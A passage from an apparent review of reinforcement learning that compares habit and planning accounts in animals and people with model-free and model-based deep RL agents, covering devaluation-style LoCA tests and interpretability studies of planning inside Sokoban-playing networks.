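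The sample of fifteen is small, and using the same keys for both choices may have made sequences unusually easy to form. Dezfouli and Balleine conclude only that model-free learning is unnecessary to explain such habits, so it may still occur. The full rats that kept pressing a lever but pulled the chain much less are hard to explain with their theory, because a sequence that runs to the end should have included both actions.

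### Memory and repetition that imitate reward learning

People can also learn from reward by remembering what happened last time. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) tested how much model-free learning remains in human choices after accounting for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind. The analysis covered seven data sets with 594 people.

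In the main task, each picture had one correct key out of three, and people learned it from feedback that was always accurate. Each block contained two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. Two pictures are easy to keep in mind, but six are too many for most people, so a slower kind of learning should have more influence with six.

Because there are three keys, every picture has two wrong ones. If negative feedback lowers the value of a wrong key, someone who makes another mistake should usually choose the wrong key she has tried less often. People did avoid their earlier errors in blocks with few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included blocks that large. In two data sets, late errors in the largest blocks were more often repeats of an earlier error than choices of the other wrong key.

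Collins fitted models that mix the choice probabilities of two processes:

P = w·P_memory + (1 − w)·P_slow, with w = ρ·min(1, K/n)

K is the number of pictures memory can hold, n is the number in the block, and ρ is memory's maximum weight. With ρ = 0.9 and K = 3, memory has a weight of 0.9 in a block of two pictures and 0.45 in a block of six. The models differed mainly in the slow process. The table shows how a single choice changes the strength of the chosen key, starting from one-third with a learning rate of 0.1.

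| Slow process | After a correct choice | After a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model-free learning that ignores errors | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Habit-like association | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In large blocks, even the version that ignores errors predicted that people would avoid their old mistakes, because memory still contributes to choices. A model could match the data only if its slow process pulled people back towards keys they had already pressed, including wrong ones. The habit-like model fitted best in all six data sets with truthful feedback. The same kind of model also fitted best in the seventh, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials.

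The habit-like process can't learn the right answers alone. In simulated choices between two options, it performed at chance. But when a simple memory of each option's latest result also influenced the choices, the simulated person chose the better option more often, and the associations came to favour it. If memory leads someone to choose A eight times and B twice, then with a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0, the association for A reaches 0.57 and the one for B only 0.19. These preferences resemble a value learner's, so researchers could easily mistake one process for the other in a two-option task.

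The evidence against value learning is strong for this task, with some qualifications. In the best model for truthful feedback, errors could strengthen an association less than correct choices did, so the process may still be somewhat sensitive to outcomes. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, although adding model-free learning did not improve the fit. Collins acknowledges that value learning may contribute more in other tasks, and that people's choices in later tests without feedback largely match the predictions of standard RL theories.

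These associations may have little to do with the slowly formed habits that psychologists set out to explain. They formed over about a dozen repetitions, and nobody devalued an outcome. Researchers who did devalue outcomes have struggled to show that even days of practice make people more habitual.

### Putting neural networks inside the model

Collins wrote every candidate model by hand, so the right one could be missing from the comparison. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing parts of a hand-written RL model with neural networks. A network can learn almost any rule from the data, so if replacing an equation with a network doesn't improve predictions of choices, the form of the equation was probably not what limited the model's accuracy.

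The researchers analysed 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial, people chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. Each option's typical payoff drifted over time. The researchers fitted the models to data from 690 people and tested them on data from 86 others. Random guessing would have predicted 25% of the choices correctly.

| Model | What sets the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
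|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written RL model | Its old value and the reward, by a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| RL model with networks | Its old value and the reward, by any rule | 60.8% |
| Context model | The reward and the old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | The reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No fixed structure | 68.3% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against standard model-free learning. The model hardly improved even when it could combine the old value with the new reward in any way, because it still used a single number for each option both to make choices and to record the past. The memory model separates these functions, and it predicted choices as well as a network with no such structure.

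A single running average doesn't record whether rewards are rising or falling, but people seem to respond to the trend. Suppose an option has a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the option pays 40 and then 60, its value becomes 52.5. If it pays 80 and then 60, its value becomes 62.5. A learner that keeps a running average should therefore be more likely to stay with the option after the falling rewards, but people were more likely to stay after the rising ones, as if they expected the rise to continue.

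*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used AI to write candidate models as computer programs and reached a related conclusion about the same kind of task. In the resulting model, the latest reward replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. An earlier large reward therefore makes the alternatives more attractive, which could also produce the preference for rising rewards.

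None of this supports a purely value-free theory. Eckstein and colleagues' memory model still turns rewards into a value for each option and uses those values to choose. It also has a separate part that learns from past actions, much as Thorndike's law of exercise describes. The results do count against the gradual updating of a single stored value, which is the usual way to model model-free learning.

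Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone, so a flexible network could have predicted each person's choices better by inferring from the early ones what sort of player she was, without describing how she learns. Further analyses suggested that this does not explain the main results, but the researchers could not fully rule it out.

### Networks with one to four units

A network that predicts an animal's choices well can be as hard to understand as the animal itself. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) therefore fitted very small networks, often with only one to four units. Each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, as a cached value does, but the data determine how it changes.

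The researchers compared these networks with more than 30 hand-written models of choices by monkeys, rats and mice. The hand-written models included model-free learners, model-based learners and learners that infer which option is currently better. Networks with the same number of changing variables as a hand-written model always predicted choices better on trials they had not seen. Modeling people's choices in three tasks took larger networks, with 5 to 20 units, perhaps because the tasks were more complex.

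One monkey chose between two options that occasionally swapped reward probabilities. A one-unit network fitted to its choices behaved largely like a model-free learner. For example, an unrewarded choice made the monkey more indifferent between the options, whereas a learner with a model of the swaps would have counted it as evidence for the other option.

In a two-unit network, when an option went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero, which the standard models did not capture. The researchers tested this rule separately by adding it to an ordinary model-free model, which then predicted the choices almost as well as the network.

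In two-step tasks, some rats and mice also moved towards indifference after a reward that followed a rare transition, which neither a model-free learner nor a planner would do. The tendency was stronger in animals that performed better (a correlation of 0.62), so it was probably not just carelessness.

Small networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each animal before they predicted better than the hand-written models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced the number of trials needed by training a large network on many individuals, then training a small one to imitate its predictions for each individual. With this method, 350 trials were enough for one representative mouse.

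### One division or many components

Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that researchers should stop describing learning on a single spectrum from model-free to model-based, because each label covers several abilities that can vary separately. They credit the distinction with achievements including a precise theory of dopamine and experiments that can detect planning.

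A model-based learner has to learn where actions lead, determine which outcomes are valuable, search for a way to reach them and then act on the plan. A drug that lowers people's model-based scores could have affected any of these abilities. Model-based and model-free learners both have to turn a taste or a sum of money into a reward, and decide when to try an option that currently looks worse.

Both must also recognise what situation they are in. Animals that have stopped responding during extinction can return to their old rate very quickly. A single cached value would recover only gradually, but an animal that recognises the old situation could reuse its old value.

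Collins and Cockburn also doubt that model-free learning is one process in the brain. Some artificial networks learn by model-free algorithms over millions of trials, while people in simple choice tasks may change their behaviour after one or two. The same equation can describe both with different learning rates. They think the dopamine-dependent process is probably slow and that fast learning relies on memory, as Collins's later experiments suggest.

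Comparisons between people support their view about habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six habit tasks and found that most of the correlations between them were close to zero or negative. The fitted learning parameters of two of the tasks had a correlation of −0.10 at most. If all six tasks measured the same habit system, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others.

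The model-based side of the dual account still has good support. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, provided some of the evidence that people who plan more also respond more to devaluation. Some of the best evidence for automatic value learning comes from people's mistakes. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports that people gave value to features of their actions that did not predict reward, and lost money as a result. They continued despite explicit instructions and long experience, and people with less working memory did so more. Neither repetition alone nor deliberate planning would explain why reward had this effect.

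Defenders can also change the model-free algorithm. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (2017) states that the basic version does not fully capture habits, and reviews extensions that let it learn at several levels or in more complex environments. This is reasonable, since the brain is unlikely to use the simplest version. But each extension makes the theory harder to refute, and a learner that chooses whole sequences by their cached values begins to resemble Dezfouli and Balleine's alternative.

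The two patterns of behaviour may also be real without coming from two built-in algorithms. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an artificial agent with two policies, one of which learns simpler behaviour. After training on the two-step task with certain settings, the simpler policy looked model-free and the other looked model-based, although the designers had not built that division into the agent.

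### What a better fit can show

A model with more adjustable parameters can usually fit the same choices more closely, so researchers need to correct for flexibility. Collins used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the observed choices under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. A model with six parameters and ln L = −100 scores 212. Adding a seventh parameter that raises ln L to −98.5 lowers the score to 211, so the parameter is just worth including. Eckstein et al. and Ji-An et al. instead tested their models on choices not used in the fitting.

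Both methods show which of the available models predicts best, but that model may still work differently from the brain. Different mechanisms can produce almost the same behaviour. For example, someone who tends to repeat her choices will often stay with an option after it fails, and so will someone who learns little from failure. Researchers who fit a model that includes only the second possibility will attribute the repetition to weak learning. If they then look for a brain signal or a psychiatric symptom related to the model's learning parameter, they may be studying the wrong process.

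A model's failure can be more informative than its success. Collins found that none of the tested models combining memory and value learning could produce the observed errors. Eckstein and colleagues showed that no update rule based only on an option's old value and its latest reward would close the gap. These results count against whole groups of models, though only for the tasks in question.

Experiments that separate how often a person takes an action from how often that action is rewarded are needed to get closer to the mechanism, and Collins recommends them for future work. For example, a computer could instruct someone to press a wrong key ten times during a block with many pictures. With the starting values and learning rate used earlier, model-free learning would lower the strength of that key from 0.33 to 0.12, while habit-like association would raise it to 0.77. When the person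 could choose freely again, model-free learning would make her less likely to press the key, while habit-like association would make her more likely to press it.

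## What is model-free about common deep RL training

Researchers have to infer from behavior how animals and people learn, but they can read an artificial agent's learning rule in its code. They can therefore check whether a learner with a known algorithm behaves as the dual theory predicts. However, engineers usually use "model-free" to describe the algorithm that changes an agent's network during training, not necessarily how the trained agent chooses.

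### Fitting cached values with a network

A table of cached values works for a rat in a task with four states, but a video game has far too many possible screens. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network. The network took the last four frames of an Atari game as input and produced one value for each available action. It learned seven games with the same design and settings, beating all earlier methods on six and outscoring a human expert on three.

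Their algorithm, deep Q-learning, changes the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = [r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a;θ)]²

The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error from the lever example. A table stores each value separately, but a network uses the same weights for every screen, so correcting one value also shifts others. This lets the agent respond sensibly to screens it has never seen, but it can also make accurate values less accurate.

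The agent also kept its last million frames of experience in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. Consecutive frames are so similar that training on them in order can make learning unstable.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions instead of choosing by stored values. The basic update is

θ ← θ + αÂ∇log π(a|s;θ)

Here π(a|s;θ) is the probability the network gives action a in state s, and ∇log π is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage Â is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. If Â is negative, the update makes the action less likely.

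Suppose a simulated rat's network has two weights, a preference for pressing and a preference for resting. Both start at 0, and the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its preference, so the rat presses half the time. It expects a reward of 0.5, presses and gets 1, so the advantage is 0.5. The direction is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the pressing preference and −0.5 for the resting preference. With α = 1, multiplying each direction by the advantage changes the preferences to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of pressing rises from 50% to 62%. If the press had earned nothing, the probability would have fallen to 38%.

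*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate the value V(s) of each state and builds the advantage from prediction errors of the form r + γV(s') − V(s). It also updates the policy several times on the same batch of experience, which can push the policy too far. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. The rat's probability of pressing has already passed this limit, because it rose from 50% to 62%, an increase of 24%, so raising it further on this batch would bring no gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

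Engineers use a relative of PPO to train language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value network. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that work, and the advantage of answer i is

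Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one answer out of four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If three are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58. Hard questions that the model rarely gets right can therefore provide a strong training signal, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

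*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still used GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match them.

### What these updates leave out

All three algorithms compute their updates from the actions the agent took, the rewards that followed, and the network's own probabilities or values. None of them uses the terms P(s'|s,a) and R(s') from the model-based calculation. When deep Q-learning needs the next state, it uses the one the game produced. The training is model-free in the sense that the update neither learns nor uses a prediction of what the environment will do.

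PPO's value network predicts only total future reward, so it holds cached values. GRPO is also model-free, although it often gets its rewards from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. The reward model serves as the environment. It scores answers that the language model has already written, and the language model does not use it to choose the next token.

None of this limits what the network computes once trained. If predicting consequences earned more reward, model-free updates could in principle produce a network that predicts them internally, and researchers have looked for such planning inside trained agents. Language models also learn to predict text before RL begins, so they may already encode a good deal about which events lead to which others. The claim that a trained agent acts without a model therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that its training algorithm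 was model-free.

### Searching a world model or practising inside one

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plans before every action. Its network turns its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. For any action MuZero might take, the network predicts the next hidden state and the reward. It also estimates the value of each hidden state and which actions are likely to be good there. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then trains its policy and value estimates to match the search results.

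MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had the rules of each game and MuZero did not. On Atari, it beat the best model-free agent of the time in 42 of 57 games. The trained agent still played Atari well when it chose moves from its policy alone, without searching. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the training method with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In Atari, search seems to have mattered more for training the agent than for choosing its moves. Extra search when choosing moves helped considerably more in Go than in Atari.

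Dreamer goes further in this direction and uses its world model only for training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents its fourth version, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game.

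Dreamer 4 first learns to predict how the game will look after each action. It then learns to predict the rewards and actions in the recordings, which gives it a starting policy. Finally, the agent plays inside the world model and updates its policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This update closely resembles PPO's. Dreamer counts as model-based because the policy learns from imagined experience, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes it as a version of Dyna. In the real game, Dreamer uses its policy without searching.

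By contrast, PlaNet, an earlier agent from some of the same researchers, stores no policy. It learns a world model and uses it to search for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. "Model-based" can therefore describe how an agent trains, how it acts, or both.

| Agent | Trains its policy or values with a world model | Searches a world model when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, PPO, GRPO | No | No |
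| Dreamer | Yes | No |
| PlaNet | No | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes |

The table shows what the designers built. It doesn't rule out planning that a network has learned to do internally.

Recent work continues both lines. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three current versions of Dreamer, which differ mainly in the kind of network that predicts what comes next. *AdaJEPA* (2026) searches a world model to choose its actions and keeps updating that model while it is in use. In a task of pushing a T-shaped object, these updates raised its success rate from 50% with a frozen model to as much as 88%.

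### A devaluation test for machines

Suppose an agent starts at a junction. The left path leads through two rooms to a coin worth 4, and the right path through two rooms to a coin worth 2. With no discounting, the agent learns to go left. Its designers then cut the reward for the left coin to 1.

A frozen agent's weights no longer change. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that engineers commonly deploy deep learning systems this way. If the coin looks the same as before and the agent doesn't observe its rewards, nothing it can observe at the junction has changed, so it keeps going left. This is true of both a PPO agent and MuZero, whose search still predicts a reward of 4. The agent's persistence therefore isn't evidence about its algorithm, just as a rat that had never tasted its spoiled food would keep pressing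 however it had learned.

A frozen agent can still change its behaviour if it observes its rewards and can remember them, as Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' artificial network did.

Suppose the agent keeps learning, and its designers place it in the last room on the left until it has learned that the coin there is worth 1. A Q-learner that updates only from its latest step will still go left at the junction, because it has not updated its values for the earlier steps. The table shows what happens when the agent starts from the junction again with a learning rate of 0.5.

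| After trip | Value of going left at the junction | Value of going on from the first room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.19 |

The agent takes four disappointing trips before the value of going left falls below 2 and it turns right. It would need more trips if the path were longer.

A planner that updates its reward model at the same rate would predict a reward of 2.5 after collecting one of the devalued coins and 1.75 after two. At the junction it would then compute 1.75 for left and 2 for right, so it would turn right on its first trip. An agent like Dreamer could also switch to turning right without another real trip, but it would first need to simulate trips from the junction and update its policy.

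Replay blurs this contrast. A deep Q-learner may still have old steps from the junction in its buffer, and if it replays them after learning that the coin is now worth less, the lower value can spread back to the junction without a new visit. The buffer then does much the same job as Dyna's simulations, and Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count it as a kind of model. But the buffer also contains old visits to the coin, with a reward of 4, and replaying these pushes the coin's value back up.

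### The LoCA tests

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned this logic into a test called local change adaptation (LoCA), in *The LoCA Regret*. The agent moves around a space with two goals, T1 and T2. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places it should head for T1. The reward for T1 then falls to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. A good planner should now head for T2 from most places outside the zone, although it has not been to any of them since the change.

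The test closely resembles outcome devaluation. It avoids the learning that takes place during an extinction test, because researchers can switch off learning while they measure the agent's choices.

In the 2020 version, the agent then trained in the whole space again, and the researchers measured how long it took to adapt:

regret = Σ(1 − fᵢ)Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test runs that reach T2 at check i, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. If the researchers check every 1,000 steps and find fractions of 0, 0.5 and then 1, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An ideal planner reaches T2 from the start and has a regret of 0.

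| Task | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid | Q-learning (model-free) | 39,520 |
| Small grid | Sarsa (model-free) | 14,920 |
| Small grid | Model-based, updating only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Small grid | Model-based, planning over all states | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa (model-free) | 7,300 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 2,240 |

On the grid, the learners behaved as the theory predicts. The full planner still had a regret of 0 when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly, so the test separates planning from fast learning. On Mountain Car, where a weak cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill, MuZero adapted faster than the model-free learner but fell well short of an ideal planner.

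In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test. They counted an agent as adaptive if it came close to the best possible total reward after training only in the zone around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both agents mastered the original task but failed to adapt to the change.

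### Why agents with world models failed

MuZero searches, but it relies on cached values where its search stops. On Mountain Car, the goals were roughly 80 to 120 steps away, and MuZero ran 50 simulations per choice. Each simulation extends the search by at most one step, so the search could not reach T2. MuZero was like the rat that looks one step ahead and then uses the old value of entering the food tray. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains its poor result, since MuZero updates values only for states it has recently visited.

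A world model can also encode an old policy. Wan and colleagues tested a learner that predicted where it would be two steps after each action. The prediction assumed that the second step would follow its usual policy, which was to head for T1. A step towards T2 therefore seemed to lead back towards T1, and the learner never learned that T2 was now the better goal. The standard successor representation has the same weakness. In van Seijen and colleagues' experiments, predicting further ahead in this way sped up ordinary learning but slowed adaptation. A five-step model had a regret of 34,770 on the LoCA test, compared with 1,680 for a one-step model.

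Dreamer and PlaNet had a different problem. Their reward models became inaccurate because both learn from a large replay buffer, which still contains many visits to T1 with a reward of 4 after the change. If half of the T1 samples are old and half are new, the best single prediction is 2.5, which still makes T1 look better than T2. The prediction falls below 2 only when more than two-thirds of the samples are new.

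Clearing the buffer causes the opposite problem. The agent then trains almost entirely on the area around T1, and because the network's weights are shared, its predictions elsewhere drift. Suppose a reward model has two weights, both equal to 2, and predicts w₁ + w₂ for T1 and w₁ for T2, so it correctly predicts 4 and 2. Training it on T1's new reward of 1 lowers both weights equally, to 0.5. It then correctly predicts 1 for T1 but predicts only 0.5 for T2, whose reward is still 2, so a planner would still prefer T1. Wan and colleagues found this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in Dreamer. With a cleared buffer, Dreamer's prediction for T1 was correct, but its predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong.

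These failures show that behaviour can be a poor guide to the algorithm that produces it. Dreamer and PlaNet were designed with world models, but an observer who saw only their choices would have classed them with the habitual rats. They resemble the rats that had not yet tasted sucrose while thirsty, which may also have planned from an outdated value.

Total reward would also have been misleading. In one of Wan and colleagues' grid experiments, model-free Sarsa earned more after the change than two of the model-based learners. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

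### Repairing the world model

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that these agents can pass if they change which samples they discard. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest samples wherever they came from, while theirs drops the oldest samples from states close to the one the agent has just visited. New visits to T1 therefore replace old samples from T1 and leave those from T2 alone. To judge which states are close, the agent explores at random early in training and learns which states are one action apart.

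With this change, both PlaNet and the second version of Dreamer adapted. Dreamer's predicted reward for T1 was about 1, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. A small ordinary buffer also gave the right prediction for T1, but the agent forgot the reward at T2. The planning method was the same throughout, which is good evidence that the agents had failed because of what their world models contained. However, the targets were only about 25 actions away, and the researchers caution that longer tasks would also make planning harder.

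Alver and colleagues gave the agent separate reward predictors for different regions. When the agent receives a reward that doesn't fit its experience, it discards the old data for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster this way than with local forgetting, even when rewards were noisy and movement around T1 became less reliable. The method suits the LoCA tasks particularly well because it divides the space according to reward, and these tasks have just three reward regions (T1, T2 and everywhere else). It is less clear how well it would work where rewards vary gradually or many of them change at once.

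Several projects in 2026 study agents that keep learning after deployment, but they mostly change how the environment works and keep the rewards the same. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), which builds on the third version of Dreamer, uses its own prediction errors to detect when the environment has changed, then discards old experience. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model-based agent driving a scale car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in how the car handled, and about 40,000 to move from a simulator to the real car. A world model therefore does not guarantee instant adaptation when the model itself has to be relearned. The study leaves changes in reward to future work.

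*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) goes further and deliberately freezes the reward predictor. After deployment, the robot updates only its model of where actions lead, so it can adapt without receiving rewards. It could learn that an action no longer achieves its goal. But if the goal lost its value, the frozen predictor would still score it as before, and the robot would fail a devaluation test despite having an up-to-date model of how it moves.

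## Experiments on what model-free training produces

Researchers have mostly used Sokoban to look for planning inside agents trained by model-free algorithms. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. Looking ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable.

### A network that does better when it waits

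Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Sokoban agent with a policy-gradient method, without giving it a search procedure or any information about how boxes move. The agent was a recurrent network, in which some activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory. This memory was laid out as a grid matching the board. The network ran its three layers three times before each move.

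After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of levels it had not seen. An agent designed to simulate possible futures solved 84% under the same conditions.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. Their agent did well on the first two. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. The agent had trained with four boxes but did only slightly worse with seven.

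To test the effect of extra computing time, the researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change, so the agent got no new information, but its network kept computing. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit is limited, with a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16. The network's thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine, so any planning it did was different from that kind of search.

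The benefit of extra steps could be a sign of planning, because an agent that merely reacted to the board should not need time to think. But the steps might also help because each part of this network's memory mainly receives information from neighbouring squares, so information about a distant wall may take several steps to arrive. Behaviour alone can't show whether the network used that time to predict what its moves would do.

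### Reading future moves from the network's activity

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans also had to influence what the agent did.

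To look for plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that it would never step there again. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if at all. The main probes used only the 32 numbers stored at that square's position in one layer of the memory.

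These probes did far better than probes that saw the same part of the board instead of the network's memory. The network had therefore combined information from elsewhere on the board to work out what would happen at each square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

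The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately over these rounds, as they would if the network were refining a plan. However, their accuracy would also improve if the network were settling on a bad route, because it measures only how well the predicted moves match what the agent eventually does.

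Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose future moves were easier to read also tended to gain more from waiting, so readable plans and the ability to use extra time developed together.

### Making the agent take the long way round

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans mattered by designing levels with a short route and a long one. In one type of level, the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes and targets, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without interference, the agent took the short route.

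The researchers then changed the network's memory while the agent played. On squares along the short route, they added the pattern of activity that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving in that direction. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so confusing the agent was not enough. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs.

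| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random patterns almost never worked there. For the agent's own route, the random results averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Some random patterns must have worked often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The probe patterns still worked much more reliably.

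This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples where the network seemed to abandon a bad route.

### How the network finds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap by examining a Sokoban network's weights directly. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels. In 59 of these, high activity at a square generally means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. The researchers call these path channels and could read plans from them without training a probe.

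Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network builds its routes with small sets of weights that pass activity between neighbouring squares. If a channel marks a push to the right from one square, these weights also mark the same push from the next square, where the box would be after the first push. The weights therefore encode how an action changes a box's position, which is part of a world model.

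If a box is in column 1 of an open corridor and the target is in column 7, the box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of columns 1 to 6. The network extends the route from both ends. In a simplified version that adds one square at each end per round, the first round marks columns 1 and 6, the second marks 2 and 5, and the third completes the route with 3 and 4.

If a wall blocks a route, the network puts negative activity at the wall. The same weights pass this activity back along the route, cancelling the marks one by one so that a different route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking. When two routes for the same box compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the connections responsible for this suppression were removed, both routes stayed active.

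The researchers also used what they had learned to modify the network, multiplying its route-extending weights by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after this change it solved a 40-by-40 level.

Model-free training produced a network that predicts the results of its moves, rejects routes that fail and chooses between the rest. This fits the definition of planning used for animals and people, although the network doesn't calculate the expected reward of each route. It loses a little reward with every step, but the activity in its path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes.

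Taufeeque and colleagues therefore consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The network's learned objective differs slightly, but harmlessly, from the reward used to train it.

### How far the Sokoban results reach

These experiments cover few architectures and few environments. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others, but all five had the same design. That design suits Sokoban unusually well. The memory has a place for every square, and the network applies the same weights everywhere, so it has to learn only once that pushing a box right moves it one square. Sokoban players can also see the whole puzzle, and the game involves no chance.

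Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network playing Sokoban, and in a network of the original design playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Architecture clearly matters, since in Guez and colleagues' experiments a recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory solved only 74% of levels after the same amount of training.

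### Learning without changing the weights

The Sokoban agents plan within a task whose rules stay the same. A network trained by a model-free algorithm can also keep learning after its weights stop changing, as Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' network does. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process creates another.

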